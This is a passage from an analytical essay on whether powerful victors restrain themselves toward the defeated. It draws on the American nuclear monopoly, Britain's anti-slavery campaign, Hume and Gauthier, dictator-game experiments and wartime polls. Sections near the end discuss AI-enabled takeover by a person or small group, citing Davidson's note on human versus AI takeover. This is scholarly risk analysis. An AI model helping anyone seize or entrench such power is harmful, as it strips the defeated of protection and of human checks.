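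This is encouraging evidence that a people with almost no power can be treated better over time. But the improvement took more than forty years, and by then most of the land was gone.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. American leaders expected their monopoly to end eventually, which gave them a reason to use it while they could. Roman senators had given much the same reason for destroying Carthage.

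Some people did argue for this. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic weapons program of any country that was not a firm ally before that program became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested for a few years that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

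Truman's government instead presented its own plan for international control to the United Nations in June 1946. The United States would give up its bombs only after a system of inspections was in place. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans went on building bombs but did not attack.

The United States held back from a war with the Soviet Union that it could not easily have won. It had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. None was kept assembled in the early years, a trained team needed about two days to put one together, and only around thirty aircraft could carry them in 1948. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet army was close enough to invade Western Europe.

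In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industry by 30% to 40%, but they did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing. American intelligence analysts thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, so Truman's advisers believed they had several more years to decide.

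There is some evidence of moral objections too. NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy written in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and would doubt that the war was just. It was written for a few senior officials, so there was little reason to say this for appearances. Later that year the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to. Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

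The political scientist Scott Silverstone, in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), argues that a norm against preventive war had real influence on American leaders in this period. He may well be right, but NSC 68 also said that an attack probably would not work, so we can't tell what it would have recommended if success had seemed likely. The norm was also fairly narrow, because these leaders objected much more strongly to starting a war than to killing civilians in one. The same government had burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945 and was planning to destroy 70 Soviet cities if war came.

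This is the weakest of the four cases as a test of premise 4. The United States had a weapon nobody else had, but it was far from dominant, and ordinary military caution is enough to explain what it did.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain dominated the Atlantic slave trade when Parliament banned British participation in 1807. British ships had carried 52% of the people sold across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar with slave labor. Britain then spent sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trade, using treaties, bribes, naval patrols and, in 1850, a short undeclared war against Brazil.

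*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral action in modern history. It estimates that the campaign killed about 5,000 British people, mostly through disease, and cost Britain 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their income in aid without commercial strings between 1975 and 1996.

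| Source of loss | Percentage of national income per year |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, including supplies for traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 |
| Loss of business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation paid to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |

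These items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of the total because it overlapped with another item. Either way, most of the cost was money that Britain stopped making. Giving up profits counts as a loss here, even if a country deserves little credit for giving up the profits of a crime, because the question is whether a powerful state will accept a large loss for the sake of people who can't harm or reward it.

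Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the patrols occupied over 14% of the navy's fleet at their peak, around 1850, and that they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. That was a modest success, because slavers shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone. The trade fell sharply only after Brazil, under British pressure, began enforcing its own ban in 1850.

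Kaufmann and Pape consider several self-interested explanations and reject them. Britain gained naval bases in West Africa, but they had almost no other use at the time. Depriving Cuba and Brazil of slaves would have helped British planters, but by the late 1830s the planters had lost their political influence, and everyone else in Britain would have paid more for sugar. Britain was not trying to please other governments either. The campaign caused a war scare with the United States in 1841 and damaged an alliance with France. British politicians and voters also knew that the campaign was expensive. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned for an end to the slave trade even though they expected to lose sales in Africa.

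Most Britons had thought slavery was wrong since at least the middle of the eighteenth century and had done nothing about it. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes how people commonly learned about the slave trade, were horrified, and then carried on as before. Kaufmann and Pape argue that this changed because a religious movement cared enough to accept the sacrifices, and because its votes mattered in the political system.

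The movement came mainly from Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who did not belong to the Church of England or were breaking away from it. They believed that Africans were children of God and that God punished whole nations for their sins. Many people took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign of his anger. The Dissenters also connected slavery with the corrupt aristocrats and clergy who oppressed them at home.

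The Dissenters therefore acted only partly out of pity. They also feared that God would punish their country. That fear was, strictly speaking, self-interested, but no amount of military power would have made them feel safe from God's judgment. In this it resembled the retribution that Herodotus's Cyrus feared when Croesus was on the pyre.

The Dissenters were never close to a majority, but both main parties needed them. In 1807 an unpopular ruling class could improve its reputation by granting a reform that would mostly affect people overseas. After the right to vote was extended in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate, while the gap between the parties in national elections from 1835 to 1857 ranged from 4% to 16% of the vote. In 1841 the government proposed to cut the duties on foreign sugar, most of which was grown by slaves. Thirty-three of its members deserted it over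 the issue, and the government fell.

Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on each other's favorite issues. Here the politicians accepted the activists' whole program, even though they could not rely on the activists' support for anything else, because opposing them was riskier.

The values behind the campaign had limits. In 1833 Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and made most of their former slaves keep working for them as "apprentices", until public protest ended this in 1838. In 1846 Parliament equalized the sugar duties, which increased the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil. The abolitionists had little respect for African cultures and hoped to turn the people they freed into pious and obedient workers. Britain seized Lagos in 1861, and its anti-slavery bases became useful when European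 powers divided up Africa in the 1880s.

Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because it involved the largest sacrifice they could find, and they think such sacrifices are very rare. The case shows that a state can sacrifice a great deal to help people who have no power over it, but it gives no reason to expect that states usually will.

### Why the outcomes differed

The conduct of powerful groups under weak constraints ranged from enslaving a people to spending sixty years trying to end slavery. These four cases show that weak constraints do not by themselves determine how a powerful group acts, but they are too few to show how likely each outcome is, and only two of them concern defeated peoples.

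Beliefs about who mattered explain part of the difference. The invaders of the Chatham Islands called the Moriori "blackfellows" and treated their deaths as an ordinary part of taking land. American reformers cared about Native people but not their way of life, so they fed children and took them from their parents. British Dissenters thought Africans had souls to save, and so wanted to free them but saw no need to respect their customs.

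Beliefs alone were not enough, though. Britons disapproved of slavery for decades before Parliament acted, and the Meriam Report would have achieved little if everyone in Washington had been free to ignore it. In both countries, a minority who cared about powerless people could make trouble for politicians who did not. The Moriori had no such allies among their enslavers, as far as the record shows, and the colonial government could ignore their petitions without risk.

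This makes it harder to divide motives into instrumental and non-instrumental ones. A Methodist who voted against slavery was acting on a value, but the minister who gave in to him may only have wanted to stay in office. The Africans had no power over either man, but the minister's dependence on voters helped them. Like a government's dependence on soldiers, this is a constraint from its own side.

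A victor whose dominance came from AI might still be a democracy, and its citizens' concern for the defeated could then influence its leaders in the same way. But if those leaders no longer needed anyone's votes, taxes or military service, citizens who cared as much as the Dissenters did might be unable to protect anybody. The fate of the defeated would then depend on the values of the few people who controlled the machines.

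## Whether values of restraint hold when nothing enforces them

### Creatures too weak to fight back

In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines people with this kind of power. He supposes that we live among a species that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply to them, so only our compassion would restrain us. They would have no property that we had to respect, and would have to hand over anything we wanted.

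Hume thinks the rules of justice, especially those about property, exist because they are useful to the people who follow them. In his examples, nobody would bother to invent property if everybody had more than they could want, and nobody would expect starving shipwreck survivors to respect it. By the same reasoning, the strong have no use for rules they could break without loss. Hume also thinks a civilized nation should stop observing the laws of war against an enemy that observes none.

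So Hume accepts something like premise 4 for justice but not for kindness. Victors who felt the compassion he expected would spare people's lives and avoid cruelty, but might take their land and govern them as they liked. The United States treated Native nations roughly this way after 1890. Hume writes that Europeans' superiority tempted them to see Native Americans much as people see animals, and that they then threw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. He therefore knew that the compassion he relied on could fail.

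Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the paragraph controversial and connects it to the idea that justice requires a rough equality of power. In *Hume on Resentment*, Annette Baier points out that the creatures can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, so they have something close to a social relationship with their masters. Hume seems to assume that the rules can't cover creatures who took no part in making them. But people can make a rule for their own benefit and then extend it to others. Britain banned cruelty to cattle in 1822, although cattle had no say in the law and could not retaliate.

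Animals are Hume's example of creatures too weak to resist people, and their treatment is not very reassuring. Many countries now have laws against cruelty, but people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Compassion has done more to prevent pointless cruelty to animals than cruelty that makes meat cheaper.

### The ring of Gyges and morality by agreement

Plato had raised a more sweeping doubt about two thousand years earlier. In the *Republic*, a speaker named Glaucon tells the story now known as the ring of Gyges, about a Lydian shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that anyone with such a ring would do the same. He says people would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and agree to be just only because they are too weak to manage that.

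In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that injustice harms the person who commits it. A tyrant, he says, is a slave to his own appetites and has no real friends, so he is worse off than a just man even if nobody punishes him. That may be true, but it would restrain only a victor who believed it.

A dominant victor might be safe even if everyone could see what it did, unlike the shepherd, who is safe because nobody can see him. The victor's leaders could still feel ashamed in front of their families or dislike being hated. They would be closer to the shepherd's position if they could also hide what they did.

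In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. He argued that rational people accept limits on their behavior because everyone gains when everyone keeps to them. People with nothing to offer are therefore outside the agreement. Gauthier accepted this, saying that animals and some severely disabled people fall beyond a morality based on mutual benefit. A defeated people whose labor was worthless and who could not fight would presumably fall beyond it too.

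Allen Buchanan argued in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) that people's ability to contribute depends partly on arrangements that others choose. Someone who can't read, for example, may be able to contribute as a farmhand but not as a clerk. By the same reasoning, a victor who had automated a country's farms and disarmed its people could hardly excuse mistreating them by saying that they now had nothing to offer. This is a good moral objection, but a victor who cared only about its own interests would have no reason to heed it.

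Gauthier's theory also contains a reason to think that restraint could outlast the interests behind it. Partners can often tell whether somebody is trustworthy. In a simplified version of his argument, a reliable person gains $c$ from each bargain, while a cheat gains $d$ from partners who trust him and nothing from those who see through him. If the chance of seeing through him is $t$, being reliable pays better when

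$$c > (1 - t)d.$$

If $c$ is 10 and $d$ is 15, a cheat does worse as long as more than a third of his partners see through him. Gauthier concluded that rational people would become the kind who keep bargains even when breaking one would benefit them. They acquire the habit out of self-interest but don't recalculate each time. A victor's leaders might have similar habits and keep them, at least for a while, after they stop needing partners.

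### How a value can outlast its causes

Even if restraint grew out of self-interest, it could outlast that interest, because what sustains a value can differ from what caused it. Humans probably evolved a taste for sugar because calories were scarce, and most people in rich countries still like it although calories are no longer scarce.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how norms can go through a similar process in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). At first a few committed people campaign for a new standard of behavior. If enough states adopt it, others follow to look respectable. Outside approval matters most at this stage. Finally, officials and professionals learn the norm as part of their work and stop thinking of it as a choice. Few people now debate whether slavery is useful or whether armies should be allowed to shoot medics. A state that first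 spared medics to please others might therefore go on sparing them after it stopped caring what others thought.

This shows that something other than interest can sustain restraint, but some norms collapse as soon as they become inconvenient. The United States entered the First World War partly because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning, and in 1930 it signed a treaty that prohibited this. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered its submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships without warning. But American leaders had a strong military reason to drop the rule, which a victor with nothing to fear would not have.

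Norms can also weaken simply because nobody enforces them. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Members of small groups could contribute money to a project that benefited everyone, and in some rounds they could pay to fine members who contributed little. Contributions were high when fines were possible and dropped when the experimenters took the fines away. People in such games seem to stop contributing largely because they see others stop, so the result is more relevant to a group of rulers watching each other than to a single ruler.

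Values could also fade when new leaders take over, which is part of Patell and Guest's type shift problem. Leaders who grew up needing allies and voters might keep the habits of restraint they formed, but their successors might never form them. So how a dominant power behaves in its first years would not be a very good guide to how it behaves over the next fifty.

### When people can keep or take money

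Economists use the dictator game to test how people treat someone who can't hurt or reward them. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, usually a stranger. The second player can't refuse or retaliate.

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of 616 versions of the experiment. On average, the dictators gave away about 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split it equally and 5% gave it all away. If victors behaved the same way, most would show the defeated some generosity, but more than a third would show none.

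But generosity depends heavily on who is watching. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran dictator games in the 1990s in which even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, and giving fell by about half. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipients and hear something about them, the average gift rose to 52% of the money. A ruler who governed a distant population through machines would be more like Hoffman's dictators than Bohnet and Frey's.

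The ordinary game also doesn't let the dictator do harm. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator an extra $5, and let some dictators take money as well as give it. In the last version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave anything | Average transfer to the other player |
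|---|---|---|---|
| give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

List suggests that a player who can only give feels selfish if he keeps everything, but one who could also have taken money can give nothing and still feel decent. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, got a similar result and concluded that the usual generosity may be an artifact of the experiment. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, corrected how Engel's study had coded these experiments and found that people gave significantly less when they could also take. With the original coding, Engel had found no significant effect.

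This matters because a victor can always take. One that could have massacred a population might feel generous for merely leaving it hungry.

The version with earned money is more encouraging. Only 13 of the 47 dictators took anything, and about two-thirds neither gave nor took, leaving the other players what they had earned. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) pooled 39 experiments on a related game, in which the dictator decides how much to take from the recipient. Dictators left recipients more than dictators gave in ordinary dictator games, but the difference was fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

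Experiments outside the laboratory have also had mixed results. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* discusses a study in which a stranger, secretly working for the researchers, gave casino chips to people at Las Vegas bus stops while another person who could have used a share stood nearby. None of the 60 people who didn't know they were in an experiment gave that person any. By contrast, Alain Cohn and colleagues, in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other offices in 40 countries. Employees tried to return 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing about $13. In three countries the researchers also used wallets containing about $94, and employees tried to return 72% of these.

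These results are nearly the reverse of what Hume expected. People who faced no penalty often showed strangers little kindness, but many respected the strangers' property. Perhaps they had learned to respect property by living among equals, and the habit carried over. That habit would protect a defeated people only if the victors still thought the land belonged to the people they had defeated. The invaders of the Chatham Islands, for instance, believed that conquest had made the land their own.

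The small stakes in these experiments are only a limited problem, because people also give when the stakes are high. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, people promised part of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. They promised a smaller share as the prize rose from 5 to 1,000 euros, but still promised about 20% when it was 1,000 euros, roughly a month's pay for people their age. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, 200 people in seven countries received $10,000 each from wealthy donors. On average, they spent over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on donations, though many of the people who benefited were presumably friends and relatives.

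A more serious problem is that the players had no history with each other. Nobody in List's experiment had had a brother killed by the other player or wanted to take that player's country. The games can show how common mild goodwill toward strangers is, but not whether it survives a war.

### What Americans have said about killing enemies

For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino surveyed Americans about an imagined war with Iran. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, respondents read a mock news article in which the United States imposed sanctions on Iran for breaking a nuclear agreement, and Iran then attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, the same number as at Pearl Harbor. They had to choose between a ground invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on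 an Iranian city to force a surrender.

About 60% of respondents approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60% approved when the number was two million, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). Approval hardly changed whether the strike killed five civilians or a hundred for every American soldier saved.

Some of this support seems to have been retributive. Stanford News (2017) reports that people who approved of the death penalty for murder were significantly more likely to support the strike, as were Republicans and older people. Views on punishing murderers might well affect how people feel about those they blame for an attack, but shouldn't affect their estimates of how to save soldiers.

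Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery challenged this view in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They repeated one of the survey's questions, about bombing an Iranian city with conventional weapons, but also asked people about ethics and the laws of war. Most respondents thought it was wrong to target civilians, and support for the bombing was lower among those who had to think about ethics and law first. They argue that Americans do have a norm against killing civilians, but that the original survey gave them little reason to think about it.

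Both studies could be right. People may sincerely hold a value and forget it when somebody describes their choice as a way to save soldiers. If so, the enemy's fate depends on whether anyone makes the rulers reconsider, as the Athenians did when they reopened the debate on Mytilene. A democracy has opposition parties, judges and newspapers that can do this, but a ruler surrounded by loyal assistants might have nobody. An AI adviser could be trained to urge the ruler to reconsider.

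The Iran survey also concerned an enemy that was still fighting, so supporters of the strike could believe they had no better way to save American lives. When Sagan and Valentino added an equally effective diplomatic option, support for the strike fell, which Sagan called good news. A victor whose AI gave it dominance could spare the enemy without putting any soldiers at risk. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many people would approve of killing two million civilians if there were nothing to gain by it.

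American polls from the Second World War bear more directly on that question. In December 1944, Gallup asked what the United States should do with Japan after the war, and 13% of respondents wanted to kill all the Japanese. In June 1945, a third wanted to execute Emperor Hirohito, and only about 7% would have left him alone or ruled through him. In August, 85% approved of the atomic bombings. A *Fortune* poll published in December, months into the occupation, found that almost 23% wished the United States had dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan could surrender.

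Fear and self-interest can't easily explain that last answer, because the bombs were supposed to bring about surrender. Almost a quarter of the respondents apparently wanted more Japanese people to die than victory required. But they were answering a pollster soon after a brutal war, and knew their answers would not kill anybody. Some might have been horrified if they had been given the power to do it.

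A small minority was also far from controlling policy. The occupation authorities shipped food to Japan and kept the emperor on his throne. Public feeling softened too, and the share of Americans who thought the bombings had been justified had fallen to 56% by 2015, according to the Pew Research Center. Wartime anger fades, but it is usually strongest when a victor has to decide what to do.

### Whose values would count

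If a third of players in dictator games give nothing and an eighth of a wartime public wants extermination, the outcome depends on how many people share the decision. Suppose three people decided by majority vote, and each had a 13% chance of wanting to kill the whole defeated population. The chance that at least two of them would want this is about 5%, compared with 13% if one person decided alone. The 5% figure assumes that the three form their opinions independently, but in practice a political dictator usually chooses colleagues who agree with him.

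The people in control may also be much worse than average. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) considers what might happen if a person or small group used AI to take over the world. He points out that people vary enormously in kindness, and he expects those willing to seize power to be unusually likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy). He worries that they might also be vengeful or sadistic.

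Even a rare trait could be common among people who seize power. If 5% of people were callous, and callous people were ten times as likely as others to take over a country, about a third of those who took over would be callous. The selection would be weaker if an elected government became dominant because it happened to be ahead in AI, but politicians aren't a random sample of people either.

Davidson also gives a reason for some optimism, which Premise 4 leaves out. Many ruthless people do harm because it helps them get what they want. Someone who already led the world and had nearly unlimited wealth would have less to gain by mistreating anyone, and might behave better once his power was secure.

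One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note made an argument much like the one that prompted this question, that conquerors had mostly been nice for pragmatic reasons. The commenter wrote that Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed its cooperation, and that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he liked better. Another commenter replied that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want, whether love or having everyone cower in fear, requires other people to be alive.

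The first commenter answered that this was hardly comforting if a ruler wanted to be feared, and that AI companions might satisfy a ruler at least as well as humans could. He also pointed out that people in rich countries keep wanting more after meeting their basic needs, and share little of their wealth with strangers. A desire for company does give even a selfish ruler some reason to keep people alive, but he would not need very many, and he would be more likely to choose his supporters than the people he had just defeated.

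Power might also change the people who hold it. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave some leaders in a laboratory game more followers and more options than others. Those leaders were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. They held a small amount of power for about an hour, so the result is weak evidence about absolute power over millions, but it gives some reason to doubt that secure rulers usually become kinder.

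### Wealth makes both mercy and revenge cheap

A very rich victor, as the earlier calculation showed, could afford mercy even if it cared very little about the defeated. The commenter's point about people always wanting more doesn't undermine this. He used a common model in which satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that an extra dollar always helps but helps less the richer one is. If a victor has wealth $W$ and spends a small amount $x$, it loses satisfaction of

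$$\ln W - \ln(W - x) \approx \frac{x}{W}.$$

Suppose that letting a population keep its land costs the victor 1. A victor with wealth of 100 loses about 0.01 units of satisfaction, while one with 10,000 loses only about 0.0001, so the richer victor needs only a hundredth as much goodwill to spare the population. Hardly anyone in the dictator games could give with so little sacrifice, so the third who gave nothing might include many people who would spare a population if it cost them almost nothing.

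But the formula applies to anything the victor might buy, including revenge. If punishing a population also costs 1, the richer victor needs only a hundredth as much hatred to do it. In experiments by Christopher Anderson and Louis Putterman (2006), people punished more when punishing cost less. Some people will even do harm for no reward. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh let players destroy each other's earnings. Players did so in fewer than one in ten decisions when the victim would know about it, but in almost four in ten when the loss could look like bad luck.

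A shortage of people has limited retribution in the past. In January 1946, General MacArthur warned Washington that trying Hirohito might require a million more soldiers to control Japan. In the American zone of Germany, about 13 million people had to fill in questionnaires about their Nazi past, and more than three million of them were liable to prosecution. The authorities did not have enough investigators or judges, and they needed many of the accused to run schools and offices, so they amnestied most of them without trial. A victor with AI investigators and robot guards could have tried all of the accused.

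That would not always be worse for the defeated, since most people in occupied Germany would have had nothing to fear from a fair and thorough court. The danger is a victor who thinks the whole population is guilty, as Cleon thought of the Mytileneans. Such a victor might once have killed only the leaders because it didn't have enough men to guard everyone else. If guarding prisoners took few people, it could imprison the whole population for life, and perhaps their children too.

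Even when mercy and revenge are both easy, mercy also has to continue every year, because a single massacre would end it. If each year brings a 1% chance that the rulers will decide to kill the people in their power, those people have about a 60% chance of surviving for fifty years and a 37% chance of surviving for a century. A kind victor could improve those odds by restoring some of the constraints on itself before less kind people take over, for example by returning land or letting the defeated vote.
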